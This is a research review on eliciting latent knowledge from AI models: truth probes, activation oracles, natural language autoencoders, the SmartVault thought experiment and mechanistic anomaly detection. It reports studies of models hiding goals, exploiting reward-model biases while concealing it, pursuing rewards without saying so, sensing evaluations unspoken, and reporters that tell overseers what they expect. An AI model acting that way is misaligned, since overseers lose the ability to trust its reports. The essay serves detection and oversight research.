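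The censored Qwen3 models that Casademunt and colleagues studied avoid this problem because nobody built them to test elicitation. Their censorship comes from a commercial model's full training, so it should resemble real concealment more closely than secret-keeping trained on a few hundred examples does. Researchers can also check the answers, because the facts are public. As with the secret-keeping models, changing the prompt drew out the facts more reliably than honesty steering, which uses activations. Activations were more useful for detecting falsehoods on the censored topics, where probes did better than self-report. But because the facts are public, these models can't show whether a method would recover something that only the model knows.

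### Questions about activations

A probe gives a score for one concept, which someone has to choose in advance. LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, instead trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations in ordinary language. The training data comes from conversations in which an instruction fixes some property, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). For example, researchers tell a model to bring up quantum mechanics, record its activations during the conversation, and train the question-answering model to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. They know the right answer because they wrote the instruction.

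Karvonen and colleagues call such readers activation oracles. They found that oracles answer better if they are first trained on a more general task, such as reconstructing the text around an activation. People can then ask an oracle any question, including whether the model thinks someone is testing it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found two faults. Rewording a question could change the scores by 10 percent in either direction. The oracles also confidently made things up. When asked to explain a model's answer to a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. A question also hints at its answer. If someone asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle can guess "yes" without finding anything in the activation.

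An oracle is a reporter in the sense of Christiano and colleagues. People can train it only on activations whose content they already know. It may learn either to read the model's knowledge or to give the answer a person would expect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared oracles trained in different ways, so their experiment doesn't show whether an oracle does better than asking the original model.

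### Natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic wanted a method that needs no labelled answers. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) turns an activation into a short text and then back into an activation. The text counts as good if the second activation is close to the first.

It has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt with a gap in it. Software puts an activation $h$, taken from one token at a middle-to-late layer, into the gap in place of a word's vector, and the verbalizer writes an explanation $z$. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced $h$, reads $z$ and outputs a vector. Training reduces the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

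$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

Here $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns to predict the activations from the explanations by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning. It generates several explanations of the same activation, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely.

Without initial training, the verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never processed an activation in place of a word. Both parts therefore train first on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which reads a passage and lists what a language model would need to consider to predict the next word. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce that activation from the list.

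The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \bar h\|^2}$$

where $\bar h$ is the mean activation. If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the reconstructions miss by 0.15, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$. The summaries alone gave 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

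### What NLAs found in audits

In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned Russian well before the model produced its first Russian word, and suggested that it was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The data independently confirmed the finding. Nobody would have thought to train a probe for this.

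A more systematic test used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Researchers first trained it on invented documents describing 52 such biases, then taught it to exploit most of them. For example, it would add chocolate to recipes because one document claimed that reward models give higher scores to those with chocolate. An AI auditor succeeded if it discovered that the model was knowingly exploiting such biases.

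Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors who could not see the training data won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one. All the auditors could question the model, so here the NLA improved on questioning alone. Auditors who could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents did well without the NLA, and using it gave them no benefit.

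It is not entirely clear where the NLA got its information in this test. Its training did not include the invented documents, but it started as a copy of a model that had learned them. The verbalizer might have detected only a chocolate recipe in the activation and supplied the rest from its own weights. Its output would still help an auditor, but it would not show that the audited model was representing reward models when it wrote the recipe.

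Anthropic also used NLAs to look for evaluation awareness that Claude Opus 4.6 did not express. The researchers generated explanations for 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response as showing awareness if any explanation referred to a test. They found signs of awareness on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark and 16 percent of the tests for destructive actions, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations.

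Flagging a response when any of 50 explanations mentions a test makes false alarms likely. If each explanation had a 0.5 percent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the rule would flag $1 - 0.995^{50}$, or about 22 percent, of responses. The low rate in real conversations is evidence against a constant error rate like this, though mistakes may be more common on text that looks like an exam. The measure also rose and fell as expected when the researchers steered the model towards or away from evaluation awareness, and it tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore use it to compare tests, not to estimate how strongly the model believes anything.

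An experiment with edited explanations gives some causal evidence. A system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two activations as a steering vector. The model gave odd numbers more often with this vector than with a random one. But the original behaviour was fragile and did not appear when the researchers used Anthropic's public interface.

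### Fluent explanations that are wrong

NLA explanations often contain false statements. One referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was nowhere in the text. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source on Korean history that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's theme were more reliable than claims about its details, and that true claims were more likely than false ones to recur in the explanations of neighbouring tokens. They advise reading for repeated themes and confirming anything important by another method.

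They could measure these errors by comparing the claims with the text. The claims that matter for latent knowledge, such as "the model suspects a trick", cannot be checked this way.

The training does not require explanations to be true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that a text can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "a text about sailing" for every activation that came from a recipe and for no others. The reconstructor could learn that "sailing" means a recipe activation and reconstruct it with low error. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the same criticism of treating reconstruction as a test of faithfulness.

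In practice, starting from summaries keeps the words close to their ordinary meaning. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations and translated them into French, reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the two parts were not relying on particular words as a private code. But a false claim stays false when it is paraphrased or translated, so this test would not catch a systematic error like the one about sailing. Deleting claims was more informative, because removing true ones hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the difference was too noisy to verify any single claim.

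It is unclear whether longer training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant, but *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that unsupported details increased even as the explanations became more useful for predicting behaviour. Chen's remedy is a reconstructor that models the whole range of activations that fit an explanation, instead of a single one. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Bazzani and Mossing used a language model near the end of training to reward true claims about the text and penalise false ones. This made checkable claims more accurate, but it can't directly correct claims about the thoughts of the model being explained.

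### Comparison with reading the text

An NLA is useful for eliciting latent knowledge only if it reveals more than people could learn from the text or the model's own answers. Bazzani and Mossing tested this by asking Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book, and the native language of someone writing in English. The model answered either from the text or from NLA explanations of a few activations taken from the text. It was more accurate with the explanations for almost all of 32 wordings of the question.

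The NLA did better than asking the same model, Qwen, but Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better than either from the text alone. People can ask a stronger model they trust when one exists, but not when the model they are studying is more capable than any they trust. Part of the NLA's advantage over Qwen may come from training, because its verbalizer was trained to describe texts and Qwen was not. Training Qwen to write similar descriptions from the text would show how much.

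Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether explanations reveal why a model made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 questions with the correct option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. If it answered the last question wrongly, a judge had to tell from the explanation whether the mark had caused the error. Improvements to the NLA that helped on most other tests did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods of reading activations, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The activations may contain little information about what the model would have done given a different prompt.

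Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not compare their measure of evaluation awareness with the model's answers to a follow-up question. They argue that such a question could prompt the model to work out something it had not considered when it gave its original response, and that a deceptive model might lie. These are good reasons to want an alternative, but it would take an experiment to show that the NLA is more accurate.

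*Split Personality Training* describes a method in which researchers train a second, honest persona into a small adapter. The adapter stays off while the model writes its normal answer, then is switched on to review that answer, with access to the activations the model has already computed. This is closer to training the model to answer questions honestly than to reading a direction in its activations, so it needs no theory of how the model represents truth. But the honest persona learns from examples that people can label, and on questions they can't check, it might also give the answers they expect.

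## Whether a truth direction can be the honest reporter

A probe fitted to statements people have labelled true or false is about the simplest possible reporter. It has one direction $v$, and its answer is the sign of $v \cdot h$. To be the direct translator, it would have to answer correctly in the SmartVault cases that people cannot label.

### Two directions that fit the same labels

Suppose the predictor's activation has two entries. The first, $t$, is 1 if the diamond is in the vault and −1 if it is gone. The second, $w$, is 1 if a person watching the video would think the diamond is there and −1 if not. People label 1,000 cases where they can tell what happened, so $t = w$ in every one. In 50 more cases, a thief takes the diamond and fakes the camera image, so $t = -1$ and $w = 1$.

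A probe with direction $(a, b)$ gives the score $at + bw$. In the labelled cases this equals $(a + b)\,t$, so only the sum of $a$ and $b$ matters. The table lists the scores for three directions with $a + b = 1$.

| Direction | Labelled, diamond there | Labelled, diamond gone | Undetected tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), "the diamond is there" | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| (0, 1), "a viewer would think the diamond is there" | 1 | −1 | 1 |
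| (0.5, 0.5), an even mixture | 1 | −1 | 0 |

All three give identical scores on every labelled case, so they have the same loss, and a million more cases of the same kind would not change that. If people labelled the other 50 cases by watching the video, they would mark the diamond as present. The viewer direction would then match all 1,050 labels, while the truth direction would match only 1,000.

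The direction a fitting method returns depends on how strongly the model represents each feature, so the method doesn't choose at random between the truth and the questioner's opinion. This differs from the suggestion in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* that an AI might choose between them by flipping a coin.

Suppose $w$ has three times as much effect on the activation as $t$, so the activation is $(t, 3w)$. The labelled cases are then $(1, 3)$ and $(-1, -3)$, and difference of means gives the direction $(2, 6)$. A tampering case, $(-1, 3)$, scores $-2 + 18 = 16$, so the probe wrongly classifies the diamond as present. If $t$ has the larger effect instead, the activation is $(3t, w)$ and the direction is $(6, 2)$. The tampering case is now $(-3, 1)$ and scores $-18 + 2 = -16$, so the probe correctly classifies the diamond as missing. Both probes classify all the labelled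 cases correctly.

### Simplicity, consistency and effects on behaviour

The labels don't distinguish between the two directions, so choosing one requires another criterion, such as simplicity. Both directions are single vectors with the same number of entries, so their size doesn't make either one simpler. The usual way to make a probe simpler is to penalise large weights. In the example, this leads logistic regression to the same directions as difference of means, so it favours whichever feature is more prominent.

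Logical consistency doesn't help either, since a viewer's opinions can be as consistent as the truth.

Effects on the model's behaviour are more promising, because an intervention can separate two features that always coincide in the data. In a labelled case with the diamond present, $(1, 1)$, changing the first entry to −1 gives $(-1, 1)$, the pattern of undetected tampering, of which nobody has found an example. If the model then predicts that a thief will try to sell a diamond while the guards watching the video stay calm, the first entry behaves like the truth. Changing only the second entry should make the model predict alarmed guards and no diamond for sale.

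This test requires candidate directions that already separate $t$ from $w$, which the labels alone don't provide. It also requires consequences that people know depend on the truth rather than on anyone's opinion. These are easy to name for a stolen diamond but harder for a claim in a science that people haven't learned. The evidence on real models is mixed. Marks and Tegmark could reverse a model's judgements of simple facts by shifting activations along a truth direction, but Ghosh found that removing truth directions barely changed the answers that models gave while playing a character.

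### When the model has no variable for the diamond

The example assumed that the model has an entry for the diamond, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that we can rely on this. They use the term ontology identification for the problem of matching a model's variables to human concepts, since the two may differ. The variables might represent atoms where people think about objects, or social patterns without representing individual people's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy mismatches, where people would not recognise the variables as abstractions at all.

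They give the example of a translator that checks whether a diamond is in the room by testing whether the model's 38th and 187th variables are equal. No direction can do this. Suppose each variable is 0 or 1, so that the diamond is present for $(0, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ and absent for $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. The direction $(a, b)$ gives scores of $0$ and $a + b$ when the diamond is present, and $a$ and $b$ when it is absent. Both pairs of scores have the same total, so no threshold can separate the two pairs.

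A linear probe would work if a later layer compared the two variables and stored the result along a direction of its own. Anyone who relies on a truth direction therefore assumes that the model already translates its variables into the human concept as part of its own task. This is plausible for language models, which have to use words like "diamond" correctly, but less so for a system that only predicts camera images and never needs the human concept.

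A mismatch also affects the direct translator more than the human simulator. Only the direct translator needs the difficult translation, because the human simulator works from the predicted video, which people can understand regardless of how the predictor produced it.

Christiano and colleagues did not claim that severe mismatches are common. They thought language models might mostly use human concepts, but also that some of the models' thinking might have no short explanation in human terms. They were unsure whether ontology identification made up 50 percent or 5 percent of the remaining difficulty.

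### Penalties that might favour the direct translator

Christiano and colleagues also looked for a regulariser, a penalty added to the training loss, that would be larger for the human simulator than for the direct translator. They tried five kinds and found a counterexample to each.

One approach penalises complexity in the reporter. This is meant to favour the translator, which needs only definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms, over the human simulator, which has to contain a whole model of how people reason. But the definitions can grow without any obvious limit as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the penalty could end up favouring the simulator.

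Another proposal penalises computing time, which should favour the translator because it can reuse results the predictor has already computed. This fails if the training questions are easy enough for the simulator to answer quickly too. Christiano and colleagues considered this counterexample less decisive than the earlier ones, because a cleverly chosen dataset might give the translator a lasting advantage.

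They also considered penalising reporters that use results from late in the predictor's computation. The idea was that the human simulator has to wait for the finished video, whereas the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that a theft takes place. The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody can notice, so the predictor can work out that viewers will see nothing wrong before it works out whether the theft happens.

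A translator depends on the details of one particular predictor, while a human simulator works with any predictor that outputs a video. This suggests penalising reporters that work with many predictors. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by checking for the expected predictor and giving nonsense answers with any other.

Finally, people could compare answers across similar situations, such as two nearly identical thefts, only one of which is visible. But a reporter might learn to pass whatever consistency checks people can apply.

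A linear probe is too simple to simulate a person itself, so it can give a viewer's answer only if the predictor already computes something close to that answer. A language model probably does compute what people would think, because this helps it predict what they write. Even a predictor of camera video alone must compute whether the video will show a diamond, which matches the viewer's opinion in all 1,050 cases.

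Christiano and colleagues compared the penalty on late results to attaching a reporter at every layer and preferring the earlier ones. Mallen and colleagues' similar rule worked on the quirky models. They read the earliest layer that does nearly as well as the best one.

### Prize entries about reading internals

Christiano and colleagues wrote the 2021 report at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that offered prizes for new proposals in early 2022. The center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. A proposal could win by overcoming all the counterexamples listed so far, but the center described a counterexample to every family of winning entries.

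Sam Marks proposed penalising reporters whose answers change abruptly when the situation barely changes. In a series of ten thefts, for example, a thief covers the camera with a picture of the vault, taking one second the first time and half as long each time after that. On the tenth theft, the cover goes up between two frames, so the video doesn't show it happening. The human simulator reports the first nine thefts but not the tenth, while the direct translator reports all ten. The Alignment Research Center objected that a small change in activations can represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores sentences, for example, inserting the word "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning.

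A linear probe always responds smoothly to changes in activations, so this penalty can't be used to choose between two directions of equal length. But people could stage such a series and see which direction flips at the tenth theft. They would know the right answers because they arranged the thefts. This test would not cover tampering that nobody knows how to stage.

Several entrants wanted the reporter to read only a few activations, hoping these would reveal where the diamond is but not what the video shows. The center replied that a predictor might keep a list of claims and store the same fact in a different place each time. This objection also applies to truth directions, because a probe reads one direction at a fixed layer.

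Another popular idea was to train a second model to guess the predictor's activations from the reporter's answers, and to reward the reporter when the guesses are good. Natural language autoencoders are now trained in much the same way. The center pointed out that a reporter could use its answers as a code, for example by giving arbitrary answers about the dark side of the moon. Šekrst and Geld later criticized natural language autoencoders on similar grounds.

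Abram Demski's entry uses the reporter to define interventions. The method changes the predictor's state until the reporter gives a different answer, reruns the later computation, and has people judge whether the reporter's other answers still fit. A complicated reporter could detect the intervention and produce answers to match. A linear probe is a fixed dot product, which can't do this, so it avoids this counterexample if a suitable direction exists.

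Other entrants proposed training reporters for a series of increasingly capable predictors, starting with one simple enough that direct translation is the easiest solution. Researchers do something similar when they extract a truth direction from one model and apply it to later versions. The center's counterexample is a predictor that learns a fundamentally new way of predicting the world. Extending the direct translator to cover this new way of predicting could be harder than adding a human simulator.

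### Whether the diamond appears for the normal reason

By October 2024, the Alignment Research Center had stopped pursuing most of the approaches in the 2021 report, as its *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* explains. The alternative it found most promising was mechanistic anomaly detection, introduced in its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Researchers using this approach try to find out why the model predicts that the camera will show a diamond, rather than trying to read off whether the diamond is there.

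They start with cases where the diamond stayed in the vault and look for an explanation of how the model's weights produce the prediction. The explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. For a new input, they check whether this explanation still applies. If a thief has left a fake, the image stays the same because the thief designed the fake to look right, so the normal explanation fails.

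More generally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output on input $x$, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will appear safe. On a new input $x^*$, the method has to determine how much of the difference

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f]$$

comes from the mechanisms that explain the variation in $f$ on trusted data. Here $\mathbb{E}[f]$ is the average over the trusted data. An unusual input can pass if the model handles it in the usual way, and an ordinary-looking input can fail.

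This avoids having to find the human concept of a diamond among the model's variables. It might also expose a model that behaves well in training for one reason and misbehaves in use for another. But it requires a precise account of what an explanation is, which the center did not have. Harmless but unusual events are also a difficulty. If a thief grabs the diamond and a guard puts it back, all between two camera frames, the diamond is there, but not for the normal reason. People would have to define "normal" broadly enough to include the guard but not the fake.

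Simple detectors already exist. EleutherAI's *MAD research update* treats detecting Bob-like behaviour in the quirky models as an instance of the problem, and Mallen and colleagues' distance measure detected it well. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) tested a wider range of internal features and scoring rules and found that they worked well only on some tasks. It concludes that the techniques may suit low-stakes uses but probably need to improve before high-stakes ones. These detectors measure how unusual the activations look but don't explain why the model gave its answer.

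The Alignment Research Center has since mostly set anomaly detection aside. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer, who speaks only for himself, calls it optional and "mostly on the back burner", and adds that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The center now mainly works on estimating a network's average behaviour from its weights more efficiently than by running it on sample inputs. It hopes to use such estimates to find out how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if no test has triggered a failure.

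Winer also explains why reading a finished model may not be enough. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If an algorithm could be hidden in a model's weights this way, analysing the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. The center therefore plans to watch structure form during training, which Winer considers necessary for probes that an adversary cannot defeat.

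The plan assumes that everything a network does has a good explanation and that people can find these explanations efficiently. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), written when he became the center's executive director again, Christiano says the first assumption is very likely true but gives the second less than even odds. He estimates a chance of about 10 percent that the center will reach its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI arrives.

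### Truth and opinion as natural features

Supporters of truth probes don't need an explanation of the whole network if truth is a natural feature for a model to represent. Burns and colleagues based their search on the idea that truth is useful for many tasks. The diamond's location affects the camera image, the weight on the pedestal and what the thief does next, while a viewer's opinion affects little beyond the viewer's behaviour. A model that predicts all of these well should make heavy use of $t$, and a more capable model might represent it more clearly.

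Several results support this. Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred better between datasets in larger models, and Cooney and colleagues found that detectors of prompted lies worked better on more capable models. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Burns and others in which strong models learned from a weaker model's labels and corrected some of its mistakes. The strong models recovered the correct answers more reliably after unsupervised training related to the task. This suggests that they already had the right concept and the labels only had to indicate which concept to use.

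Farquhar and colleagues argue that what people believe is just as natural a feature for a model trained on human text. Suppose the training text is a guard's report about the vault. Guards report their own beliefs, so the diamond's location affects the report only through $w$. A model that predicts such reports needs $w$ at least as much as $t$. In experiments, unsupervised methods often picked up a character's opinion or a claim's political leaning. Harris and colleagues also point out that the strong models corrected only some label errors, and that training tends to preserve simple, systematic ones such as agreeing with the user.

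These positions are compatible because a model can represent both truth and opinion, and greater capability could make both clearer. The result of fitting a probe depends on how prominent truth is relative to opinion. In the example, multiplying both effects by ten would leave the viewer direction just as dominant.

Finding both directions would be useful even if people couldn't tell which was which. In the example, the two directions give different answers on exactly the 50 tampering cases, so people would know where to investigate. The Alignment Research Center similarly thinks that a collection of reporters would provide most of the value if even one of them were a direct translator.

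### The worst case and the usefulness of partial evidence

Christiano and colleagues want a solution that works however training shapes the model. They fear that a method could work on human-level AI but break down soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop a replacement. Many of the optimists they describe expect latent knowledge to be easy to elicit in practice, perhaps through interpretability. Others expect weaker AI systems, whose work people can still check, to help solve the problem before it becomes serious. In 2026, Christiano estimated a 20 to 30 percent chance that existing alignment and control methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI.

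A truth direction fails this worst-case standard because one plausible case in which the fitted direction follows opinion is enough to rule it out. But the Alignment Research Center acknowledges on its website that by using this standard it may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic models, and linear representations of truth could be such a structure. The counterexamples show that a truth direction isn't guaranteed to work, though it may still work in the models people actually build.

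Auditors can use evidence that falls well short of a guarantee. Cooney and colleagues defend what they call the weak hope by arguing that people ultimately want to prevent harmful behaviour, whatever the model believes. A model may also have a harmful goal it isn't aware of, which even complete honesty would not reveal. But they also argue for seeking stronger evidence about belief, because the most dangerous plans may require a model to be aware of its goal across many conversations. Evidence that the model believes it has such a goal could then be more informative than a single harmful act, which might be a mistake.

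Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from the long-term goal of fully understanding networks towards immediate uses of this kind, such as monitoring activations and investigating incidents of misbehaviour (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Cooney and colleagues' study, the only detector that still worked well on trained lies was the judge that read the model's reasoning. If written reasoning becomes less useful, even an imperfect reading of activations becomes more valuable.

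The case for using a reading as a lead is strong when people can confirm it in another way. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used explanations of activations to find out why a model answered in Russian, the faulty training data confirmed their conclusion. The SmartVault problem is harder because a thorough enough thief leaves no evidence that could confirm the reading.

### Questions beyond human checking

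Most of the relevant experiments, including those on quirky models and hidden goals, only simulate the case where people cannot check the answers, because the researchers knew them. Such experiments can show that a method fails to generalize from easy questions to hard ones, but not that it would succeed on questions nobody can answer.

Harris and colleagues present their training method as relevant to latent knowledge, but they too tested it on tasks that people can check. During training, they tell the model how easily its evaluator accepts wrong answers. When they later use the model, they describe a stricter evaluator. On one-digit addition, this reduced the rate at which the model accepted wrong sums from 47.9 to 21.6 percent on average, although three of the nine training runs did not improve. The Alignment Research Center had considered a similar proposal in the prize contest. It objected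 that the model might learn how its actual evaluators behave and do badly when told to imagine one better than any that could exist. The addition results can't settle that objection, because it is easy to find evaluators who get one-digit sums right.

The search for unspoken evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer, because nobody has a record of what the model suspected. The indirect checks on that measure are useful evidence, but they don't give an error rate.

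The lack of an answer key may also slow future progress. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods outperformed those of 28 experienced human researchers. Chen and colleagues chose these failures because benchmarks can measure success on them, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as a task that is hard to supervise.

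Researchers could get an answer key by recording a probe's readings on open mathematical conjectures or forecasts, then scoring them once a proof or an event settles the question. This would test the probe on questions that nobody could answer when it gave its readings. It would not cover questions that are never settled, such as whether the diamond is in the vault when every sensor will keep showing it there.
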